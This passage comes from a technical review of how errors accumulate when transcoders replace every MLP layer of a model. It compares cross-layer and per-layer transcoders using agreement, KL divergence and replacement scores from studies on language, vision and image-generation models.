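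Such tokens would distort training because the loss is a squared error. If one token's vectors are 20 times as long as the others and the transcoder's relative error is the same on all of them, that token contributes 400 times as much to the loss as each of the others. In a text of 128 tokens, it would account for 400/527 of the loss, or about 76%. Zhuo and colleagues rescale each layer's activations to a common average size, but this multiplies every token in the layer by the same factor, so the first token's vectors would still be much longer than the others.

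Keeping the first token could also make the FVU misleadingly low. Its very long vectors would account for most of the variance, so a transcoder that reproduced them well would have a low FVU even if it did poorly on ordinary tokens.

The first token in a language model can attend only to itself, so its residual stream depends only on which token it is. If every text starts with the same marker, the residual stream at that position is the same in every text, and so is the transcoder's error. All later tokens can attend to that position, so one bad reconstruction there can affect the whole text.

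Under full replacement, transcoders also run on the first token. A transcoder whose training data excluded first tokens was never trained on inputs like them, so its output there could be badly wrong. One remedy is to keep the original MLPs at the first position. If every sequence starts with the same marker token, their output there is constant, so little interpretability is lost.

Scores are hard to compare when studies handle the first token positions differently. Dropping those positions from an average removes their bad predictions, but the transcoders' errors there can still lower the scores of later tokens. If the original MLPs run at those positions instead, later tokens attend to vectors there that contain no transcoder error. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they discarded positions 0 and 1, which could mean either procedure.

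### Later positions and short training texts

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders on sequences of 128 tokens. A transcoder processes one position at a time, so it can run on longer texts. But the stream at token 1,000 can contain information that is rare or absent in short texts, such as the fact that a name has reappeared after several pages. If the transcoder has no features for such information, its fresh error will be larger there. Some models, such as GPT-2, also add a learned position vector to each token's embedding, and training on 128-token texts doesn't expose a transcoder to the vectors for later positions.

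Later tokens also attend to more earlier tokens, all of which may contain errors. Both effects suggest that a replaced model should agree less with the original as a text goes on. However, more context usually makes the next token easier to predict, and a small error rarely changes the top choice when the original model is confident.

An average over all positions can't show which effect is stronger, so any decay with position is inferred from the mechanism, not measured. Researchers could measure it by running both models on long texts and computing agreement and KL divergence at each position. The texts would need to be longer than the ones the transcoders were trained on, since a test on 128-token texts would miss most of the effect described here.

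### Scoring given text and generating new text

Researchers usually measure top-token agreement by running both models on the same fixed text. If the replaced model gets token 20 wrong, it still receives the real token 20 before it predicts token 21. Errors in the residual stream spread to later tokens through attention, but the input tokens are always correct.

In free generation, the replaced model receives its own choices. Suppose that both models always choose their top token and that the replaced model agrees with the original on 90% of tokens. If each token is treated as independent, the chance that a 10-token continuation matches exactly is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Small differences in agreement become large over longer texts:

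| Agreement per token | Exact match over 10 tokens | Exact match over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

Assuming that tokens match independently is a simplification, and real results could be better or worse. Variation between texts raises the chance of an exact match. If the replaced model agrees on every token in half the texts and on 80% of tokens in the other half, its average agreement is 90%, but about 55% of 10-token continuations match, compared with 35% under independence. Variation within a text lowers the chance slightly. If five of the ten tokens are certain to match and the other five each match 80% of the time, the average is again 90%, but the chance of an exact match is 33%.

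A model that always picks its most likely token tends to write more predictable text than people do, and the original and replacement models may agree more often on predictable text. A test on web pages could therefore underestimate how long the two models keep generating the same tokens.

After the first mismatch, the two models are continuing different texts, so comparing them token by token is no longer very informative. Exact match counts a continuation as a failure whether it means the same thing in different words or has one wrong digit that changes the answer to a sum.

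Choosing a token also removes some error. If the replacement model assigns different probabilities from the original model but still picks the same token, the next input token is exactly right. Errors at earlier positions remain in the residual stream, where attention can carry them to later positions, but the token choice adds no new error.

KL divergence adds up over a continuation without any assumption of independence. If the original model writes the text by sampling from its own probabilities, then

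```
KL(whole continuation) = Σ_i (average KL at token i)
```

where each average runs over the openings that the original model writes. A divergence of 0.1 per token becomes 5 over 50 tokens. A typical continuation by the original model would then be about 150 times less probable under the replacement, since e^5 is about 148. The sum uses only openings written by the original, however, so it doesn't measure how badly the replacement behaves after it has gone off course.

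### Patch tokens in a vision transformer

Vision transformers can be used to separate errors at the token that produces the output from errors at the tokens it attends to. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. Many versions add a [CLS] token, whose final vector summarizes the image. All the tokens can attend to each other, unlike tokens in a language model.

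In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on two 12-layer image encoders from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They classified each image by comparing its final [CLS] vector with CLIP's vectors for the possible class names. They replaced the MLPs at the [CLS] token only, at the patch tokens only, or at all tokens, and errors passed on to later layers.

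*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* defines "3→11" as replacing layers 3 through 11, counting from 0. Its supplement states that accuracy on patch tokens improves as more layers are replaced, but the supplement's own figures contradict this and support the definition. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset, "11→11" for patch tokens gives exactly the original accuracy of 61.65% with all three types of CLT. This must happen if only the last layer is replaced, because the last MLP writes to the patch tokens after the final attention layer, so the result never reaches [CLS].

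The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy for ViT-B/32, the encoder with the fewest patches (each 32 pixels wide), and a CLT that keeps the 128 strongest features per token in each layer. The original model scores 61.65%.

| Layers replaced | [CLS] only | Patches only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 61.74% | 51.12% | 51.12% |
| 3–11 | 61.69% | 54.20% | 54.84% |
| 5–11 | 61.59% | 59.52% | 59.96% |
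| 7–11 | 61.86% | 61.69% | 62.08% |
| 10–11 | 61.39% | 61.25% | 61.20% |
| 11 only | 61.31% | 61.65% | 61.31% |

Replacing the MLPs with transcoders at the [CLS] token barely affects accuracy at any depth. Replacing them at the patch tokens only from layer 7 onward doesn't reduce accuracy, but replacing them there in all twelve layers lowers it by 10.5 points. Also replacing them at [CLS] causes no further loss, so almost all of the loss comes from errors at the patch tokens, which [CLS] attends to.

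Poor reconstruction in the early layers doesn't explain this. This CLT explains at least 96% of the variance in layer 0 but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9. Those harder layers were among the ones the researchers could replace without loss, and the loss appeared when they also replaced earlier layers. This fits the idea that later layers spread and amplify early errors, which have more attention layers and MLPs ahead of them. It doesn't prove amplification, because replacing layers 0 to 6 also adds seven more sources of error.

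Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that [CLS] tolerates replacement because its CLT reconstruction draws on features from many layers, so an error in one layer matters less. Patch reconstructions depend mostly on features from their own layer. The test setup may also contribute. When only [CLS] runs on transcoders, the patch tokens keep their original MLPs, so [CLS] reads nearly correct patch vectors at every layer. When the patch tokens run on transcoders, the vectors it reads from them contain errors.

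Unchanged accuracy doesn't mean unchanged predictions. In a separate test on CIFAR-100 with the same encoder, Chatzoudis and colleagues compared the predictions themselves:

| What was replaced | Change in accuracy (points) | Predictions that changed | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS], layers 0–11 | +0.07 | 10.4% | 0.034 |
| [CLS], layer 11 only | −0.04 | 5.4% | 0.010 |
| Patches, layers 0–11 | −11.1 | 35.2% | 0.412 |
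| Patches, layers 7–11 | +0.05 | 15.0% | 0.079 |
| Patches, layers 10–11 | −0.13 | 2.5% | 0.002 |

Replacing patches in layers 7 to 11 left accuracy the same but changed about one prediction in seven, so corrections and new mistakes must have nearly cancelled out. Even the replacements that appear harmless in the accuracy table therefore reduce agreement with the original model.

The size of the loss depends on the encoder and the type of CLT. On ImageNet-100, with all tokens and layers replaced, the score of the encoder with 16-pixel patches fell from 84.34% to 83.12% with a JumpReLU CLT, but to 70.78% with a CLT that keeps the features with the largest absolute values. With the same full replacement, PLTs did slightly better than CLTs on the encoder with 32-pixel patches, scoring 53.89% against 51.12% on CIFAR-100 and 70.10% against 68.90% on ImageNet-100.

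These results only partly carry over to language models, which make a prediction at every token and use attention to pass information from each token to later ones. But the comparison suggests that a test replacing MLPs only at the final token of a prompt would greatly understate the damage from replacing them at every token.

### Four denoising steps in an image generator

Denoising image generators have something like free generation, because each step's output becomes the next step's input. FLUX.1[schnell], the generator that *DifFRACT* studies, starts from random noise and runs its whole transformer four times, removing some noise each time. The first 19 of its 57 blocks keep text and image tokens in separate streams, each with its own MLP, and the streams interact only through attention. *DifFRACT* replaced both MLPs in each of the first 16 blocks, 32 in total. The other 41 blocks stayed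 original, so the replacement is full only within the first 16.

One test generated images from 512 prompts with attention live and compared their final latents, the compressed images that the generator decodes into pixels, with the original model's. A second test used the error-corrected model at just one of the four steps and the original model at the others.

| What ran in place of the original | Cosine similarity, mean (median) | Mean squared error, mean (median) |
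|---|---|---|
| 32 transcoders, no correction, all four steps | 0.7839 (0.7960) | 0.4786 (0.4313) |
| Error-corrected model, first step only | 0.9854 (0.9889) | 0.025 (0.020) |
| Error-corrected model, second step only | 0.9982 (0.9986) | 0.0031 (0.0026) |
| Error-corrected model, third step only | 0.9997 (0.9997) | 0.00054 (0.00049) |
| Error-corrected model, fourth step only | 1.0000 (1.0000) | 0.000079 (0.000074) |

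If the two latents are about equally long, a cosine similarity of 0.784 means that the squared distance between them is about 43% of either one's squared length. The normalized squared errors of the individual transcoders ranged from 0.04 to 0.30 for the image stream and from 0.001 to 0.011 for the text stream. The final error is therefore larger than that of any single transcoder, although these measures apply to different vectors. The composition, object placement and style survived, and most differences were in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The similarity of 0.78 is hard to judge because the comparison includes no reference value, such as the similarity between images from two different prompts.

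The error-corrected rows use a model that differs from the original only by rounding errors, yet using it at the first step produced a final error about 300 times as large as using it at the fourth. Each additional later step multiplied the mean squared error by roughly 6 to 8. The original model ran all of those later steps, so the growth comes from the generator, not from transcoders reading altered inputs.

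Part of the difference may arise because the early steps settle what the image contains. *DifFRACT* reports that suppressing the text features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. The text stream supplied 89.9% of the influence on the traced image features at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Transcoder errors in the text tokens should therefore matter most at the start, when there are also more steps left to amplify them.

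## Agreement and loss measured in fully replaced language models

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues reported small losses from replacing one layer. People working with transcoders were already warning that replacing several layers at once degrades a model much more, though they had no standard score for full replacement. Measuring how much more requires running the fully replaced model on real text, which Anthropic did in 2025.

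### Anthropic's test

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with 300,000 to 10 million features on their 18-layer model. They replaced all of the model's MLP layers with each CLT and measured how often the most likely next token matched the original model's on a set of prompts. With the largest CLT, it matched on 50% of them.

The prompts are short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, excluding its books. One ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled". Another ends partway through a sentence about students working in a lab "over the", and the next word is "summer". Each prompt tests one prediction, but the transcoders run on every token of the passage, so errors at earlier tokens also affect that prediction.

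The researchers sampled passages and target tokens at random, then kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This limit removes tokens they call "boring", which almost any model would get right. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who use the same kind of prompts for another measurement, also describe the target tokens as rare and non-repeated.

The original model is right about every token in this set by construction, so agreeing with it means predicting the real next token, which the replacement does half the time. This comparison favors the original model because the set excludes the tokens it got wrong. If the original is well calibrated, for example, it is right about 60% of the tokens it predicts with 60% confidence, and the set includes only those correct predictions. Another model of equal quality would miss some of them and get some of the excluded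 tokens right. The replacement's loss on ordinary text could therefore be closer to the original's than 50% agreement would imply. Agreement is still the relevant measure for researchers who want to explain this particular model, because a replacement that is right for other reasons doesn't explain it.

The test also has some sampling error. Ameisen and colleagues used 260 prompts to evaluate attribution graphs, which take a lot of compute to produce. If the agreement test used the same number, the 50% figure would have a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus six points.

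They call this a "hard" evaluation because one error anywhere in the computation can severely degrade the result. The 50% figure applies only to the 18-layer model. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has nearly twice the reconstruction error, so there is no reason to expect the same figure there.

### What the filter does to the figure

Agreement would probably differ on unfiltered text, because the filter removes the tokens whose predictions are hardest to change and many of those whose predictions are easiest to change.

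A small calculation shows how much confidence matters. Suppose the original model gives its top two tokens probabilities p₁ and p₂. For the replacement to change the order, it has to bring the two probabilities at least level. The smallest KL divergence that does this moves both to their average, m, and leaves every other token alone:

```
KL_min = p₁ ln(p₁/m) + p₂ ln(p₂/m),   where m = (p₁ + p₂)/2
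```

| Original's top two probabilities | Smallest KL divergence that can change the top token |
|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.025 |
| 0.79 and 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 and 0.03 | 0.55 |

A disturbance more than large enough to change the top token in the first two rows could leave it unchanged in the last two. Anthropic's test set contains no tokens like the one in the last row, and putting them back would raise the agreement.

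The filter also removes every token that the original model gets wrong. On those tokens, the original model usually gives several candidates similar probabilities, so a small error can change the top prediction. Including them would lower the agreement.

The net effect depends on how common each kind of token is. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of tokens are confident predictions with 95% agreement, 25% are like those in Anthropic's test, with 50% agreement, and 45% are tokens the original model gets wrong, with 35% agreement. Overall agreement would then be 57%. If agreement on the wrongly predicted tokens were only 20%, overall agreement would be 50%. Agreement somewhat above 50% therefore seems more likely on ordinary text, but it isn't certain.

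Leaving out repeated tokens probably makes the test harder too. Ameisen and colleagues describe how a model can finish "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" by attending to an earlier "Aunt Sally" and copying the name. This relies mostly on attention heads, which a full replacement keeps from the original model. Text with many repeated names and phrases could therefore contain more tokens that the replacement can predict without accurate MLPs, as long as errors don't make the heads attend to the wrong tokens.

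Others who cite the result often omit these conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes it as agreement on about 50% of prompts from the Pile, which a reader could easily take as a figure for ordinary text.

### Larger dictionaries and the two baselines

Agreement rose with the number of features in the CLT. On the 18-layer model, L0 stayed roughly constant while reconstruction error fell, so the larger CLTs didn't improve by activating more features. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps along with the number of features. The improvement reflects both changes, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

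They compared the CLTs with two baselines. One was a set of PLTs, which matched the original less often than CLTs with the same total number of features. (A CLT feature has more decoder vectors than a PLT feature, so an equal number of features doesn't mean an equal number of parameters.)

The other baseline was the model's own neurons, with every activation below a chosen threshold set to zero. A higher threshold leaves fewer active neurons, and these tend to be easier to interpret, so the researchers marked the range where the neurons were about as interpretable as the transcoder features. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons on reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite the study as also finding the neurons worse on KL divergence.

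A third baseline, in which all 17 MLPs always output their averages, would help interpret the 50% agreement. Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar constant-output MLP in their one-layer tests. Comparing this baseline's agreement with the 50% would show how many of the matches come from the embeddings and attention heads, which the replacement keeps, and how many come from the transcoders. At a high enough threshold, the neuron baseline approaches a similar case, in which the MLPs output nothing.

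### Pruned neurons with a trained correction

Shabalin and Piotrowski returned to the neuron baseline with a different way of selecting neurons and a small amount of training. They worked with Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, whose MLPs are gated. Each neuron takes two readings of its input x, passes one through a nonlinearity σ and multiplies the results:

```
a_i    = σ(W_gate,i x) · (W_up,i x)
MLP(x) = W_down a
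```

The activation a_i can be strongly positive or negative, and the two signs respond to different input directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two features, one for each sign. In every layer they keep the k activations with the largest absolute values (k = 32, 64 or 128) and set the rest to zero.

This procedure may be a fairer test of neurons than Anthropic's, in which Ameisen and colleagues zeroed every activation below a single threshold. In Qwen 3, activations grow by about a factor of ten from the early layers to the late ones, so a single threshold for the whole model would keep too few neurons early on or too many later. Keeping a fixed number per layer avoids this problem. Anthropic's threshold would also discard strongly negative activations. If the 18-layer model has similar growth, and if its neurons can take large negative values, Anthropic's neuron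 baseline was weaker than it needed to be.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested several corrections to the pruned output, which they call y:

```
No correction:        ŷ = y
Linear map:           ŷ = W_recon y + b
Map and skip:         ŷ = W_recon y + W_skip x + b
Map, skip and rank-1: as above, plus a rank-1 term for each active neuron
```

The linear map changes little about how one would interpret the model. Since y is a sum of neuron activations times decoder vectors, multiplying it by a matrix is equivalent to giving every neuron a new decoder vector. The number of active units stays the same. The skip connection compromises interpretability more, because it carries information from the MLP's input to its output, bypassing every neuron and feature.

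They trained the corrections for 10,000 steps on 128-token sequences from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The training loss combined each layer's FVU with the KL divergence between the replacement's predictions and the original's, scaled to match the FVU loss. They evaluated the neurons and a set of existing PLTs in the same way, on 200 batches of FineWeb.

The result matters for error accumulation only if they replaced all the layers at once. If they had replaced one layer at a time, the KL divergence would measure the harm each layer does by itself. Their wording strongly suggests that they replaced all the layers together. They define replacement as how well the replacement model approximates the original "when taken as a whole", they say they follow Ameisen and colleagues, and they trained all the corrections jointly.

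As in Gemma 3 4B, pruned neurons with the linear map had lower KL divergence than the transcoders across the models, despite higher FVU. In the comparison across models, adding the skip connection also brought the neurons' FVU below the transcoders'. The paper plots KL divergence against L0 for each model, so its evidence is a consistent ranking rather than a single figure like Anthropic's 50%.

The Gemma 3 models stand out because their uncorrected pruned neurons have an FVU above 1 and their transcoders have higher KL divergence than Qwen and Llama transcoders with similar L0. Shabalin and Piotrowski link both results to an extra normalization that Gemma 3 applies to each MLP's output. This normalization could push FVU above 1 by stretching the pruned output back to full length. If the pruned and true outputs are equally long and have a cosine similarity of c, the squared error is 2 − 2c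 times the squared length, so it exceeds the squared length when c is below 0.5. Without the normalization, the pruned output would often be too short, which usually gives a smaller error than a full-length vector in the wrong direction.

### How fair the comparison is

The neurons had two advantages over the transcoders. The linear map was trained partly on KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons did better, while ordinary transcoders are not. The map was also trained on FineWeb, which supplied the test text, whereas the transcoders came from several sources and were trained on other text. The Gemma 3 transcoders, for example, were trained on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's own training data.

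The size of the first advantage may vary between models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), whose public *Gemma Scope 2* release supplied the Gemma 3 transcoders, finetuned a few of their dictionaries with a KL term in the loss. If any of those were among the baselines, the difference in training was smaller for them.

In a fairer test, researchers would also train one linear map per layer on the transcoder outputs, with the same loss and text, and then compare the KL divergence again. The transcoders' features would stay fixed, as the neurons did. If the gap closed, most of the neurons' advantage would have come from the KL training. If it remained, the choice of active units would matter more than how well the decoder vectors suit the rest of the model.

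Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neurons already capture the structure relevant to replacement, and that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behavior. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that a few dozen active neurons per layer carry enough information to produce better predictions than the transcoders did. Uncorrected pruned neurons had high KL divergence in Gemma 3 4B, so the neurons were good enough only after training on the model's output.

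### Why better reconstruction can do more harm

FVU and KL divergence can rank two replacements in opposite orders. For example, suppose an MLP's output has a total variance of 10, with 1 in a direction that later layers use and 9 in directions they don't use.

| Replacement | What it reproduces | FVU | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of the ignored part, half the variance of the part that later layers read | 5% | Harmful |
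| B | Only the part that later layers read, perfectly | 90% | None |

Training on squared error would choose replacement A, even though its error affects the next layer, which may then pass on a larger one. Training on the model's output would choose replacement B, because its error doesn't affect later layers. Real layers don't divide their outputs so cleanly, but the example shows why knowing the average reconstruction error isn't enough to determine the damage from replacing every layer.

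Shabalin and Piotrowski note that researchers preferred transcoders to SAEs trained on MLP outputs partly because transcoders gave lower KL divergence at similar FVU. They found that neurons, in turn, gave lower KL divergence than transcoders at similar FVU.

For an August 2025 post, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations trained several types of transcoder for GPT2-small on 100 million tokens and compared their replacement scores on 260 prompts. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with skip connections had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity, but their replacement scores were no better. The researchers suspect that the skip connections pass errors from earlier layers directly on and amplify their effect.

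They also continued training some transcoders end-to-end, on the model's final output. This lowered the replacement model's KL divergence but, to their surprise, did not improve the replacement score. A plausible explanation is that the extra training moved errors into directions that affect the output less, without reducing the errors' share of the graph.

In Shabalin and Piotrowski's results, the replacement score and KL divergence favor different methods. Graphs built from pruned neurons had lower replacement scores than the Gemma 3 transcoders at about 10 to 100 active features per token, although the corrected neurons had lower KL divergence. The score's use of absolute values could contribute to this, because two error terms that cancel each other still count as a large influence from errors, even though they would do little harm in an uncorrected run. The replacement score is therefore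 a poor guide to how a full replacement will behave.

### Other published figures

Several other projects provide the parts for a full replacement or report measurements similar to a test of one. McDougall and colleagues released transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and CLTs for the two smallest. Anyone with enough computing power to run them can build full replacement models from these without training the transcoders.

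*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) presents an open-source library for training CLTs and tests it on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama CLT has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in total, and took 17 hours to train on eight GPUs. Across the two models, the CLTs explained about 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95.

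Explained variance of 70–80% means an FVU of 20–30%, roughly twice the error of Anthropic's largest CLT on the 18-layer model. In the graphs, the unexplained part appears as error terms, which lower both scores. One example graph, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. These figures show that much of the influence in the graphs passes through features, but they don't measure how often either model would still predict the same token if its transcoders ran without correction.

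*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how language models store and retrieve information for agents, reports much higher agreement. Its replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. The test used 50 prompts for each stage of the memory task, while Anthropic's used varied passages chosen to be difficult. It is also unclear from the description whether the replacement included the transcoders' error terms. If it did, agreement near 100% would be uninformative.

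Some researchers replace attention as well. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and attribution graphs, hosts a circuit-tracing tool by the research group OpenMOSS that uses sparse attention replacements called LORSA. Replacing the attention heads adds another error at each layer, so agreement in such a model would reflect both sources of error. Comparing its score with Anthropic's would require a separate run in which only the MLPs were replaced.

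The table collects the results on language models. "Corrected" means that the researchers added each transcoder's error back.

| Source | Model | Replacement | L0 | Test text | Corrected? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | CLT, 10 million features | 88 over all layers | Pile tokens predicted correctly with under 80% confidence | No | 50% top-token agreement |
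| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Gemma, Qwen and Llama models | PLTs | Roughly 20–150 per layer | FineWeb | No, as described | Higher KL divergence than corrected neurons |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Same models | Top neurons with linear map | 32, 64 or 128 per layer | FineWeb | No, as described | Lower KL divergence than PLTs, higher FVU |
| Lindsey and colleagues | GPT2-small | Transcoders finetuned end-to-end | Several settings | 260 prompts for the replacement score | Only for the replacement score | Lower KL divergence than before, no better replacement score |
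| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | CLTs | Low | Prompts for attribution graphs | Yes | Replacement score about 0.8, completeness about 0.95 |

The two rows from Shabalin and Piotrowski can be compared with each other because they use the same models, text and measure. The row from Lindsey and colleagues compares transcoders before and after finetuning, so its result holds within that study. Anthropic's 50% can be compared only with the results for PLTs, smaller CLTs and thresholded neurons in the same study. The scores in the last row are for corrected models, so they come from a different kind of test.

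The L0 column can also be misleading, because a CLT feature can write to many layers but is counted only once in the total. A PLT for Gemma 3 4B with 47 active features per layer would have about 1,600 active over all 34 layers, if the layers are alike, which is 18 times the 88 in Anthropic's CLT. But if those 88 features were spread evenly over the CLT's 17 layers and each wrote to its own layer and every later one, the average MLP replacement would use about 47 of them, the same number as in the PLT.

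## Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders compared under full replacement

Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs match the original model's top token more often than PLTs with the same total number of features. One possible reason is that a CLT builds part of its output at layer 12, for example, from features that fired in earlier layers, where the residual stream contained fewer errors. The PLT at layer 12 uses only the residual stream at that layer, which contains the errors of every transcoder before it. But the CLT design also sends an early mistake to every later layer, and it may let a CLT reproduce the model's outputs without reproducing its computation.

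### The error recursion for a CLT

As before, d_l is the gap between the two residual streams, ΔA_l is the change it causes in the attention output, and e_l is the fresh error. Let Δa^l be the change the gap causes in the activations of the features at layer l. For a CLT,

```
d_(l+1) = d_l + ΔA_l + Σ (l' = 1 … l)  W_dec^(l'→l) Δa^l' + e_l
```

For PLTs the sum shrinks to one term, W_dec^l Δa^l. Chatzoudis and colleagues run their vision CLTs by the same rule.

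Features at layer l' respond to the gap at layer l', no matter which layer they write to. The first transcoder's input contains no error, so Δa^1 is zero, and first-layer features contribute exactly what they would on the original activations. If the gap grows with depth, a CLT output that relies on early features should change less than a PLT output that relies only on the current layer.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. It treats the gap as a single number, and each of 17 layers adds a new error of 1. Each transcoder's output also changes by 10% of the gap that its features read.

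| Where the features that write to a layer sit | Gap after 17 layers |
|---|---|
| All in that layer (PLTs) | 40.5 |
| Spread evenly over that layer and all earlier ones | 25.0 |
| All in the first layer | 17.0 |

The example gives all three designs the same fresh error, which is generous to the last one.

### All features in the first layer

The last row is a limiting case. No later encoder reads an altered stream, so every Δa is zero and the recursion adds up to

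```
d_(L+1) = Σ_l e_l + Σ_l ΔA_l
```

Each transcoder's output is the same as it would be on the original activations, so the clean-input and error-propagating protocols of Bushnaq and colleagues would give identical scores. New errors would still add up and spread through attention.

A CLT like this would copy a real transformer badly. Its features read one token position in the first layer and write only to that position, so they can't use anything that attention brings there later. In "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", attention has to bring information about Jordan from earlier tokens to the final one. If some of it arrives at layer 8, no first-layer feature at the final token can supply the MLP outputs that depend on it, so the fresh errors from layer 8 onward will be large. A trained CLT therefore needs some features in later layers, where they read altered inputs.

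Relying on early features also makes a transcoder less responsive to errors. When an error reaches layer 10, the original MLP's output would change, and some of those changes might dampen the error. The part of a cross-layer transcoder's layer-10 output that comes from earlier features stays the same. A cross-layer transcoder may therefore amplify errors less than per-layer transcoders do, but it may also correct them less.

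### One early mistake, written to every later layer

Suppose a CLT feature at layer l' has the wrong activation, too high by δ. By the end of the model, its decoder vectors have moved the stream by

```
δ · Σ (l = l' … L)  W_dec^(l'→l)
```

If a first-layer CLT feature has 17 decoder vectors of length 1, all pointing the same way, an error of δ in its activation moves the residual stream by 17δ in total. The same error in a PLT feature with one such vector moves the stream by δ. Later PLTs read the stream again and may amplify that error, leave it unchanged or counteract it. The CLT feature's other 16 contributions are added regardless of the activations in later layers.

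This can also align the fresh errors of different layers. If a CLT feature fails to fire on the original activations, its missing contribution affects e_1, e_2 and every later e_l. In the earlier calculation with 17 errors, even slight alignment more than doubled the total. PLT errors can also align if all the dictionaries lack the same concept, but in a CLT a single feature's failure is enough.

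### The Copenhagen chain

Ameisen and colleagues compare the PLT and CLT graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is Denmark. The PLT graph contains a path of length seven made up of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, layer-1 features replace the whole path.

Such chains risk "chain-breaking", where a researcher can't trace the influence any further back because the PLTs have no feature for one step. If the transcoders capture each of the seven links 90% of the time, independently, all seven are present 0.9^7 = 48% of the time, while a single CLT feature with the same reliability is present 90% of the time.

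This calculation suits tracing better than it suits the output of a full replacement. The residual stream carries the first four links forward even if the fifth is missing, so a missing link weakens the signal without cutting it off. On average, both designs lose 10% of the signal. The PLTs often lose a little of it, while the CLT occasionally loses all of it. Which is better depends on how many missing links the prediction can survive:

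| The prediction survives if | Seven PLT features | One CLT feature |
|---|---|---|
| No link is missing | 48% | 90% |
| At most one link is missing | 85% | 90% |
| At most two links are missing | 97% | 90% |

In practice the links aren't independent. A missing link weakens the signal and makes the next feature less likely to reach its threshold, so long PLT chains are more fragile than they appear in the table.

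### Graph scores and path lengths

The graphs favor CLTs too. Ameisen and colleagues list these values for the largest dictionaries, with 10 million features each:

| Measure | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from prompt to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

These values probably describe individual graphs rather than averages over the test prompts. The path lengths appear beside links to two graphs for a capital-city analogy, apparently the Copenhagen prompt, and the scores appear beside links to two graphs for another prompt, apparently "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Plots of the averages over many prompts show the same pattern. Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the average scores more than any other change in method, while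 adding features brought large but diminishing gains.

The two completeness scores are almost equal, although the replacement scores are far apart. Completeness measures only immediate inputs, and in both graphs about a fifth of the influence at each step comes from error terms. The replacement score covers whole paths, so it falls with every additional step. If each CLT step keeps 80% of the influence, 2.3 steps keep 0.80^2.3, or 0.60. If each PLT step keeps 78%, 3.7 steps keep 0.78^3.7, or 0.40. Both are close to the listed replacement scores. With paths of 2.3 steps, the PLT figure would be 0.56.

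This check is rough because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts. But it suggests that the CLT's higher replacement score comes mostly from having fewer steps, with little difference in the error at each step. In a full replacement, fewer steps would mean fewer reads of an altered stream, which is the benefit the recursion predicts. The graphs don't measure that benefit, because they come from a model with its errors added back.

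### Responses to a disturbance

In the perturbation test on the 18-layer model, PLTs and CLTs had similar cosine similarities. The PLTs had lower normalized squared error one layer after the perturbation, but over several layers the errors of the largest PLTs accumulated slightly faster than those of the CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the CLT may benefit here from shorter paths through the model.

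The PLTs' early lead also fits the recursion. Suppose a disturbance enters just before layer 6, and 40% of the CLT's output at layer 6 comes from features in layers 1 to 5. Those features have already fired, so that 40% can't respond to the disturbance, whereas the original MLP and a PLT can both change their whole output.

The squared errors depend on the size of the disturbance, so the researchers rescaled each disturbance to change layer 6 by a fixed fraction of the layer's magnitude. The test supports a small advantage for the CLT over long distances at the largest dictionary size. However, it leaves out new error and can't show how much of the difference in top-token agreement comes from that advantage.

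### Full replacement in a small language model and in vision models

If CLTs resist propagated errors, their scores should drop less than PLT scores when errors can reach later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues ran a version of this comparison on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, replacing all four MLP layers at once. They trained PLTs and CLTs on the model's final output, giving some the original residual stream as input and others a stream altered by the earlier transcoders.

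Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) trained on the original model's residual stream added as little as 0.18 to the cross-entropy loss when they were also tested on it. PLTs trained this way added about 2.9 to 3.5 when errors could propagate between layers. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) showed the same pattern. The mismatch between training and test made the added loss 3 to 20 times as large, so reading some features from earlier layers didn't prevent the increase in these CLTs.

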